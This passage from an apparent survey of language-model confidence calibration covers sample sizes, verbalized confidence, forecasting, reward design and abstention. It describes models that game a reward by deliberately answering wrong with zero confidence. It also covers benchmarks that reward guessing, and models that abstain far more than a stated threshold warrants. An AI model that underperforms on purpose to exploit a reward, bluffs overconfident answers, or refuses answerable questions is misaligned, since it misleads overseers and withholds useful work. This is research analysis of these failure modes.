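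The evidence supports clustering at both extremes mainly for mathematics and coding, and it supports clustering at the easy extreme only where a model already scores highly. SimpleQA and *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, provide evidence against clustering at the easy extreme. On ListQA, most models scored zero on a large share of questions and had partial scores spread across the rest, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had peaks at both ends. None of these studies directly supports the claim that the questions people send to deployed assistants cluster at the easy extreme. An operator can check part of that claim without labels by plotting the assistant's confidence on real questions.

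### Sample sizes in clinical statistics

A perfectly calibrated model can look badly overconfident by chance when it is checked on a small sample. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, which covers how many patients are needed to check a risk model. They took a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, simulated outcomes on the assumption that its predictions were exactly right, and drew 100 calibration curves, each from a sample of 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk on these curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1.

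They then calculated how many patients are needed to estimate different measures. The calibration slope shows whether predictions across the whole scale are too extreme (a slope below 1) or not extreme enough (above 1), and estimating it with a 95% interval 0.3 wide takes 949 patients. Net benefit measures a model's value at one threshold. When it is divided by the share of patients who deteriorate, estimating it with an interval 0.2 wide takes only 407 patients at a threshold of 0.3 and 38 at a threshold of 0.1.

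*External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found a similar contrast for a model that diagnoses blood clots in deep veins. With 461 patients, about 100 of whom had a clot, the interval for net benefit at a threshold of 0.1 was only 0.08 wide. Narrowing the interval for the calibration slope to a width of 0.2 took 2,430 patients. They also found that the slope is harder to estimate when predictions are close together, as they are when a language model reports nearly the same high confidence on every question.

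An operator who cares about a single threshold needs more labels than these results seem to suggest if that threshold is high, because each error then carries more weight. At a treatment threshold of 0.1, a needless treatment counts only one ninth as much as a correct one, so a few more or fewer hardly change the estimate. At a deferral threshold of 0.9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, and at 0.99 it cancels 99. With the error rates in the 1,000-answer example, estimating net benefit to within 0.1 takes about 800 labelled answers at a threshold of 0.9 and about 19,000 at 0.99.

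Net benefit also averages over every answer the system gives, so a precise estimate of it can leave accuracy near the threshold almost unknown. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give a formula for the accuracy of all cases above a threshold. Written for any group of answers, it becomes

labelled answers needed = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (SE² × share of answers in the group),

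where SE is the standard error the operator wants. Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, which means an SE of about 0.026. The assistant gives 870 of its 1,000 answers at a threshold of 0.9 and gets 21 of them wrong. For that whole group, the formula asks for only about 40 labelled answers, too few for the formula itself to be reliable because only about one would be wrong. For the 40 answers in the band, with 80% accuracy and a 4% share, it asks for about 6,100 if the operator labels answers at random.

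Riley and colleagues recommend simulating many calibration curves at the planned sample size and checking how much they vary. The curves should ideally be precise across the whole scale, and at minimum around the thresholds that matter for decisions. With 949 patients, the curves for the covid-19 model differed by 0.05 to 0.15 over most of the scale. That may be precise enough for a treatment threshold of 0.3, but it would be of little use to an operator deciding whether accuracy is above or below 0.99.

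### When a thin band matters

In the 1,000-answer example, only 4% of cases are near the threshold, so mistakes there matter fairly little overall. At the usual prices of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, the assistant's 21 errors and 130 deferrals cost 340. If its accuracy on the 20 answers just above 0.9 really is 80%, sending them to review as well would save 20, or about 6% of the total. An operator might reasonably spend the labelling budget elsewhere.

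The calculation assumes that real questions have the same spread of confidence as the test set. If 200 of every 1,000 real questions fall in the band instead of 40, and accuracy stays the same, the saving rises from 20 to 100. The spread could shift because users phrase questions in unexpected ways, ask about new products or bring more complicated cases than those in the test set.

An overall calibration score can also hide serious problems in small groups within a test set. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that use hospital records and chest X-rays to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. One model had an overall ECE of only about 2%, but its confidence was badly miscalibrated for conditions with few examples. Deferring its least certain cases lowered its average AUROC, which measures how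 well it ranks patients, from 0.739 for all patients to 0.705 for those remaining. When they gave rare conditions more weight in training, the AUROC with deferral rose to 0.764, although overall ECE more than doubled. The study examined rare conditions, but overall ECE also gives little weight to rare confidence levels.

The 6% figure also assumes that cases in the band have ordinary stakes. Suppose the 20 answers just above 0.9 are all about large refunds, where an error costs 50. With 80% accuracy, each answer costs 9 more than a review on average. The assistant then loses 180 on those 20 answers, more than the 170 it loses on all 17 errors among its 850 most confident answers.

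## Do language models use the middle of the confidence scale, and accurately?

Most models asked for a percentage give one of a few round numbers near the top of the scale, so even a test set full of doubtful questions yields few cases with mid-range confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer on three question sets, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses, and the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values.

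| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers with it | Accuracy on those answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% |

In every row, the most common confidence value exceeds the accuracy by 10 to 29 points. All six values reach the support assistant's threshold of 0.9, though every accuracy is below it. Under the assistant's penalties, Gemini would answer the 68.4% of questions on which its stated confidence is 100, with a regret of 1.1 per question.

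A confidence of 100 from Gemini also seems almost uninformative, because the answers it gave with that confidence were right about as often as its answers overall. But Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. With these accuracies, the AUROC couldn't be higher than about 0.65, even if the lower confidence values ranked the other answers perfectly, so one of the published figures must be wrong. The concentration of confidence values doesn't depend on those figures.

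### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Part of the clustering comes from a preference for certain numbers, whatever they mean on the scale. When Dai and Wang asked for a confidence between 0 and 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's values were still multiples of five, compared with 94% on the usual scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models stayed near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's values covered only 3% of the available range.

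A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model does the task. A score of 1 means no information is lost. With the 0 to 20 scale, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than either.

The shorter scale also lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but most of that gain may come from the way ECE sorts answers into bins. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. A practical drawback of the shorter scale is that its highest values correspond to 0.95 and 1, so an operator whose threshold is 0.99 can accept only answers given with complete certainty.

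Some models use the middle of the confidence scale and others avoid it. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, including 50 that only someone who had been at the scene could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale on this set, and its accuracy rose with its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported either about 25%, the chance of guessing right, or between 80% and 100%. Opus had a Brier score of 0.103 and Flash-Lite 0.367, where lower is better. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

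The choice of questions therefore explains some of the concentration in other studies, since a good model should rarely report 50% on questions it can nearly always answer. It doesn't explain all of it, because Flash-Lite answered the same questions as Opus. Even on the unknowable questions, 25% was often slightly too low. The better models guessed right more than a quarter of the time, presumably because some wrong options were less plausible than others.

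### The cost of having few thresholds

If a model reports only a few confidence values, an operator has only a few places to put the threshold. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, an Amazon study, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Across the whole set, the model used eight confidence values between 0.6 and 0.98, and it gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 0.95.

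Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of cases gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. An operator who wanted at least 98% had to use the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7% of cases and gave 98.7% accuracy.

The jump is real, but the target makes it look worse than it is. On a set of about 870 sentences, the model made 14 errors in 664 answers at the lower threshold, and one fewer would have met the target. Moving to the higher threshold sends 140 more cases to review and avoids about seven errors, or one for every 20 extra reviews. That isn't worth doing at the support assistant's prices, but it would be if an error cost as much as 100 reviews.

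Merdjanovska and colleagues filled the gap between thresholds with the probabilities that the model assigns to each digit as it writes its confidence. Instead of taking the number at face value, they calculate

confidence in % = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d), summed over the digits d from 0 to 9.

Suppose the model writes "95", but gives the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 0. Averaging the possible digits by their probabilities gives 88 for the tens and 4.5 for the units, so the confidence becomes 92.5%. This method turned the eight confidence values into 630, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of cases. It requires token probabilities but no extra call to the model.

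An operator without token probabilities can also reach a point between two thresholds by rejecting a random share of the tied cases, as Franc and colleagues' optimal strategy allows. Rejecting about 24 of the 140 cases at random would give an expected accuracy of 98% with 26% of cases rejected. The difference from 28.1% could be due to chance, so the digit probabilities had no clear advantage at this target. They did help over the full range of rejection rates on four datasets. They left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.234 compared with 0.235, so the finer values were no better calibrated than the coarse ones.

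Comparisons between methods can also mislead when a method uses few distinct confidence values. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share rejected, and evaluators often summarise it by the area underneath. With eight values, the curve has only a few real points, and if evaluators join them with straight lines, the area includes results that no threshold produces. The last segment matters most, because accuracy is 1 by convention when every case is rejected, so the line rises from the last real point to a perfect score. This segment is long if the method gives most cases its highest value.

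Agreement among four sampled answers can take only a few values, so its rank depends on how the curve is drawn between real thresholds. With straight lines, it had an area of 0.808 and came first of five methods. With steps, which keep accuracy flat until the next real threshold, its area was 0.683 and it came last. Confidence from token probabilities had an area of 0.723 either way, ranking last with straight lines and third with steps. Steps slightly underestimate accuracy in the middle of the curve, where random rejection of tied cases would do a little better. They are right on the last stretch, because rejecting a random part of the most confident group leaves its accuracy unchanged.

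### Accuracy at mid-range confidence

Because few answers have mid-range confidence, a low ECE is weak evidence that the confidence there is accurate. Models also report high confidence on many questions that belong in the middle or lower part of the scale. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small models correctly answered 16% to 29% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options, but their verbalized confidence averaged 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. Token probabilities were less inflated, with an ECE of 0.50 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.78 for verbalized confidence.

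Scores based on token probabilities can rank doubtful answers well. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) divided one such score for Qwen2.5-7B into five ranges, and accuracy rose from 20% in the lowest to 40%, 52%, 83% and 93%. The score separates middling answers from good ones, but it runs from about 5 to 19 rather than from 0 to 1, so it doesn't give the operator a probability to compare with a threshold.

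Agreement among models' repeated samples tends to be higher than their accuracy throughout the scale. In the reliability diagrams of *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), almost every bin showed overconfidence, except for three of the lowest. Most wrong answers had an agreement close to 1, so the models kept repeating the same mistake.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) are more optimistic in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. Over 36 combinations of model and question set, they found that accuracy rose with agreement between a model's answers to the same question, and they used this to recalibrate confidence without labels. The model answers each question twice, and the operator records whether the two answers match. The share of matches among many questions with similar confidence estimates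 how often the model repeats its answer, and isotonic regression maps the original confidence to that rate.

The result can be no more accurate than the assumption behind it. The remaining calibration error is at most the error in estimating the repeat rate plus the average difference between the repeat rate and accuracy. Where a model repeats its mistakes, that difference is large, and adding more unlabelled questions won't reduce it.

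### Questions with a known probability

On some questions, even the best possible answer should come with mid-range confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test made up of such questions. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for each guess, so the researchers could compare the model's confidence with that probability directly instead of estimating it from a sample of right and wrong answers.

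The best possible guesses are right 56.8% of the time on average, which puts much of the test in the middle of the scale. Five models marketed for reasoning were well calibrated. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.063 for Claude Sonnet 4, and their average confidence was 53.5%, close to their average score of 54.2%. Six chat models scored almost as well, averaging 52.8%, but their average confidence was 66.5%, and their ECE ranged from 0.085 for GPT-4o to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3.

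Rounding by itself did little harm to calibration. Claude Sonnet 4 gave round numbers in 98.8% of its responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18%, yet both were far better calibrated than Claude Haiku 3. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a stated confidence by at most 2.5 percentage points. In Dai and Wang's results, calibration suffered when models used the same few round numbers for answers with very different chances of being right.

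Across all 11 models, confidence varied too little with difficulty. On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% but the true probability was 9.6%. On easier questions, the models tended to be underconfident. The gap on the hardest questions wouldn't affect the support assistant, because both figures are far below its threshold of 0.9. It would matter to an operator whose threshold is between the two figures because an error costs only slightly more than a review.

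LifeEval tests one favourable kind of uncertainty, because the life tables are public and a model can work out the probability from the question. A support assistant that recalls only part of a refund policy has to estimate how likely its own answer is to be right, and good results on life expectancy don't show that it can.

### Forecasting

Forecasting questions are closer to that problem, because the model has to judge how well its knowledge lets it predict an event whose outcome it can't look up. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Each model answered yes or no and gave a probability of "yes".

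Nel reports the number of forecasts in each bin, which makes it possible to calculate intervals. The published "accuracy" in each bin appears to be the share of questions that resolved to "yes", so a forecast of 0.1 on a question that resolved to "no" counts as 0. The table converts the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 into confidence in the answer it gave the higher probability, so a probability of 0.3 for "yes" becomes a confidence of 0.7 in "no".

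| Confidence | Average confidence | Forecasts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.56 | 70 | 51% | 40% to 63% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.64 | 60 | 68% | 56% to 79% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 66 | 62% | 50% to 73% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.85 | 48 | 77% | 63% to 87% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.95 | 56 | 77% | 64% to 86% |

Here the model did use the middle of the scale. About two thirds of its forecasts had confidence between 0.5 and 0.8. On those, its average confidence was 65% and its accuracy was 60% (interval 53% to 67%), a gap that could be due to chance. Above 0.8, its average confidence was 90% and its accuracy was 77% (interval 68% to 84%), so it was clearly overconfident. An operator with a threshold of 0.6 could use these forecasts roughly as they are, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would accept forecasts that are right about three times in four.

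These figures are approximate. They imply an overall accuracy of 66%, but Nel reports 69.3%, so on some questions Claude's yes-or-no answer must have contradicted the probability it gave.

The published bins for the other four models are harder to use. GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 0.5 only once in 300 questions, although 60% of the questions resolved to "no". It evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, rather than the probability of "yes". This error largely accounts for the reported accuracy of 33.7% for its most confident forecasts and for its ECE of 0.395. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning made calibration much worse depends heavily on that ECE.

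Nel's separate count of wrong answers avoids the problem. GPT-5.2 had an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%, which is still a large gap. Its answers were wrong 30% of the time when its confidence was above 0.7 and 28% of the time when it was above 0.9. Qwen3-235B was wrong about 32% of the time whether the cutoff was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would send more forecasts to review and hardly improve the accuracy of the rest.

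Averages can also hide the size of the worst gap. *CHAIN* (2026), which presents a forecasting system, sorted a language model's direct forecasts into ten bins. The root-mean-square gap between forecast and outcome was about 21 points, and the largest gap was 39. The system reduced these to about 12 and 23 points.

Probabilities in the middle of the scale can be well calibrated and still contain little information. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question, without search access. On questions that resolved in the second half of 2025 or later, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216. The best of the four models improved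 on that by 0.033, which a perfectly calibrated forecaster would achieve with forecasts that typically differed from the overall share by only 0.18.

Newer versions were no better, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Scores varied more between topics than between the Claude models. For Sonnet 4.5, they ranged from 0.126 on weather to 0.195 on sports. Li and colleagues expect search to help, so models with current information could make considerably more useful forecasts.

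### Results by task

Verbalized confidence that is reliable on one task can do more harm than good on another. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on medical exam questions (MedQA), 60 competition mathematics problems (AIME) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The table gives the range across the models. On their Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages net benefit over all thresholds, a model that always abstains scores 0.

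| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 75% to 92% | 3% to 14% | 0.39 to 0.76 |
| AIME | 5% to 85% | 6% to 85% | −6.52 to 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 9% to 33% | 49% to 84% | −3.86 to −0.48 |

On SimpleQA, every model scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question. The AIME scores are uncertain because the set is small. Grok-3 Mini, for instance, scored 0.48 with a margin of 0.44.

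GPT-4o's results show that a model can look calibrated by coincidence. On MedQA its accuracy was 91.3% and its ECE 3.5%, so its average confidence must have been between about 88% and 95%. On SimpleQA its accuracy was 21.4% and its ECE 70.5%, so its average confidence was about 92% if it was overconfident throughout. Its confidence barely changed between the two tests, while its accuracy fell by 70 points. A low ECE on exam questions may therefore mean only that the model's accuracy on them happened to match its usual confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 did lower its confidence on SimpleQA, but far too little, averaging roughly 67% confidence with an accuracy of 17.6%.

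When Wu and colleagues had the models list three candidate answers with a probability for each and used the one rated most likely, Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA improved from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.86 to −0.42. Accuracy hardly changed, and all five models in this test still scored below 0.

Isotonic regression on labelled questions lowered Llama 3.3's calibration error (ECE) from 68.1% to 1.5%, but the recalibrated confidence was of little use for choosing which questions to answer. Llama scored 0.024 after recalibration, and would have scored about 0.020 by reporting its overall accuracy of 19.4% as its confidence on every question. Recalibration stopped the model from doing harm, mainly by lowering its confidence on almost every question.

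### How a model produces its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports experiments on Gemma 3 27B that suggest models do more than read out their token probabilities when they state a confidence, so verbalized confidence may add information to those probabilities. In the prompt, the answer came first, then a line break, and later the request for a confidence. A language model processes text in order, so what it computes at the line break can't depend on the request.

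The researchers copied the model's internal state at the line break from a question it had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence disturbed the output much less. Swapping the state at the token right after the line break had no such effect.

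They then blocked the model from using certain earlier text at the position where it writes its confidence. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than a control. Blocking the line break changed the stated value in about 21% of cases, in a version of the prompt with few words between the line break and that position. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it has written it, store the result and retrieve it when asked. The patching and swapping results also held for a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

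Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects information that the token probabilities lack. This fits Merdjanovska and colleagues' finding that confidence computed from the digit probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability of the answer did.

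At least in small models, stated confidence omits some of the information the model holds about whether its answer is correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and that its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.554). A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states reached up to 0.837 on the same questions. The difference suggests that training could make stated confidence much more informative without teaching the model anything new about the questions.

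### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Researchers were concerned about how training affects calibration before the current models existed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by He and colleagues, which found that instruction tuning and training on human feedback could worsen the calibration of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. According to Cacioli, Tian and colleagues found in the same year that the stated confidence of such models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities.

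Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward depends on both the confidence and whether the answer is right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on three small models of two to four billion parameters.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one left the models overconfident, because their stated confidence, c, did not affect the reward. Training with only the Brier score, which gave −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. If a model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is negative unless p is 0 or 1. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to give a deliberately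 wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Adding 1 for a right answer removes this incentive. The expected reward under honest reporting becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so the model always gains by answering as well as it can. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. On those questions failing on purpose still pays. Tan and colleagues found the predicted pattern on a set of questions about documents, some of which they had removed. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the double penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones.

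The single Brier penalty and a reward with the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score both produced well-calibrated confidence on a large set of mathematics problems. In most tests, they also kept accuracy about the same as rewarding correctness alone. On a harder mathematics set, though, the Behavioral Alignment Score reward lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the easy questions from 53% to 33%, possibly because it gives the model less incentive to improve. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the expected reward by 0.2 if only correctness counts, by 0.08 with the single Brier penalty and by about 0.045 with the Behavioral Alignment Score reward. Larger models might react differently.

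Cacioli tried a simpler method on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following a preregistered rule, Cacioli then trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was correct. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points, because nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95% and the model could not learn low confidence from them.

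In an exploratory second attempt, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. Accuracy again fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The trained model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22.3% of its 5% answers and 77.1% of its 95% answers.

The middle of the scale is probably empty because of the training targets. Gemma had answered 84.6% of the questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. For a model of similar accuracy, the U-shaped distribution that Wang fitted to success rates would put only about 36% of questions at these extremes, so Gemma's targets were unusually polarised. An operator could recalibrate the two values to 0.22 and 0.77, which would make the confidence accurate for most answers. This would be useful with a threshold of 0.6, but with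 a threshold of 0.9 the system would defer almost everything.

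## Do language models act on their own confidence?

In the earlier sections, software outside the model usually compared the model's confidence with the threshold. Many assistants have no such software, so the model itself chooses whether to answer, write "I don't know" or ask for help. Good calibration improves that choice only if the model uses its confidence to make it.

When a system outside the model enforces a confidence threshold, raising the threshold can't increase coverage, the share of questions answered. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information they needed for each TruthfulQA question and rate their confidence in each item. The system let a model answer only if its average rating reached the threshold. Coverage fell from 94.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 93.7% at 0.8 and 87.6% at 0.9. Accuracy isn't guaranteed to match the threshold. At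 0.9, the models answered 89.7% of the accepted questions correctly, slightly below the threshold.

### Scoring with a stated threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

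Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing any of the others correctly. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60, and the one that guesses scores about 64.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the prompt and scoring answers by the net benefit formula described earlier. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only if p is above t. The penalty is 3 at a threshold of 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 0.9. At 0.9, the guessing model would score 64 − 36 × 9 = −260, while the other model would still score 60.

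Under this proposal, evaluators tell the model the confidence threshold, t, before it answers. Otherwise, a model that answers readily does best when penalties for errors are small, and one that abstains readily does best when they are large, so no single model can be best under every penalty. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for giving the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident. Evaluators can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence score.

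*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule for both training and evaluation. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the expected score from answering is p − t and no penalty exceeds 1. Either rule gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to estimate p and compare it with t.

### Raising the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models respond to such penalties. Their test, RiskEval, gave ten models questions from HLE (questions at the frontier of expert knowledge), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "ABSTAIN", and deducted λ points for a wrong answer. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and asked for a confidence with each answer. The best confidence threshold for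 answering is λ/(1 + λ), which runs from 0.09 to 0.99 over that range. The prompt never stated this threshold, so models had to work it out from the penalty.

Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty rose. Confidence should stay stable, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but abstention should have risen steeply. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.91. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on HLE averaged only 0.51, yet its decision to answer or abstain matched its confidence on just 19% of questions. An extra instruction to use confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference for any model. Both versions of the prompt also asked for "your best answer", which may have discouraged abstention.

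Wang and colleagues then applied the best threshold to the models' stated confidence. On HLE at penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-mini's score, divided by 1 + λ, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for abstaining every time, because their stated confidence was so inflated that too many wrong answers passed the threshold. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was underconfident, so following its stated confidence would have slightly lowered its average score over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425.

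### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), based on a four-phase experiment. In Phase 1, four models answered 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA and could not abstain. The researchers recorded a recalibrated confidence based on token probabilities and, in a separate request, a stated confidence.

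In Phase 2, the models got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions, mostly those where its Phase 1 confidence had been low. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate its natural threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The threshold was about 77% for GPT-4o and 74% for DeepSeek, but only 38.6% for Gemma 3 27B, which therefore tended to answer even when it was more likely to be wrong than right.

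Phase 3 tested whether Gemma's internal confidence affects how often it abstains. The researchers took the difference between its internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

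This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but that something may not be an estimate of correctness. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of the "abstain" option, and that margin already reflects how likely the model is to abstain. Their estimate that shifts in confidence explain 67% of the effect has the same weakness, because it counts a lower probability of abstaining as higher confidence.

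In Phase 4, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100%. It told the model to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, and to choose the fifth option if that chance was below the threshold. The fifth option now meant asking a better-informed model for help, so this phase tested deferral. All four models deferred more as the threshold rose. The researchers fitted a rule for T, the instructed threshold at which a model was equally likely to answer or defer:

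T = shift + scale × confidence + an adjustment for the question's difficulty.

A model that obeyed the instruction would have a scale of 1 and no shift or adjustment. Gemma's scale was 0.66, so 10 extra points of confidence offset only 6.6 points of instructed threshold. At 80% confidence, Gemma should have kept answering until the instructed threshold reached 80%. But it was already as likely to defer as to answer at a threshold of about 54% on the hardest questions and, by the fitted coefficients, about 62% on questions of average difficulty. The scale was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen 80B and 1.80 for GPT-4o.

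A scale close to 1 doesn't mean that a model follows the instructed threshold, because it can switch from answering to deferring very gradually. According to the fitted curves, at a given confidence, the threshold must rise by 46 points for Gemma to go from deferring 20% of the time to 80%. The rise is 86 points for GPT-4o and 109 for DeepSeek, which is more than the full 0–100% range. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) notes that GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so it should have answered them all.

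### Models, prompts or confidence signals?

The two studies partly measure different things. A model can abstain more on questions where its confidence is low, as in Phase 2, and still not move its cut-off when the penalty for errors rises, as in RiskEval. They do disagree about whether an instruction can move the cut-off. The choice of confidence signal can't explain this disagreement, because researchers can count abstentions without measuring confidence.

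Prompts explain some of the difference. RiskEval's models had to derive the threshold from a penalty, while the Phase 4 prompt stated the threshold, described the comparison and offered a numbered option for deferring. Even with that prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. Their results therefore come from models and prompts already known to produce abstention.

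Moon separated the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the threshold. The main test used 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters, and 500 short factual questions. The prompt stated the threshold and the scoring rule. In half the conditions, it also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives average abstention rates.

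| Prompt | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

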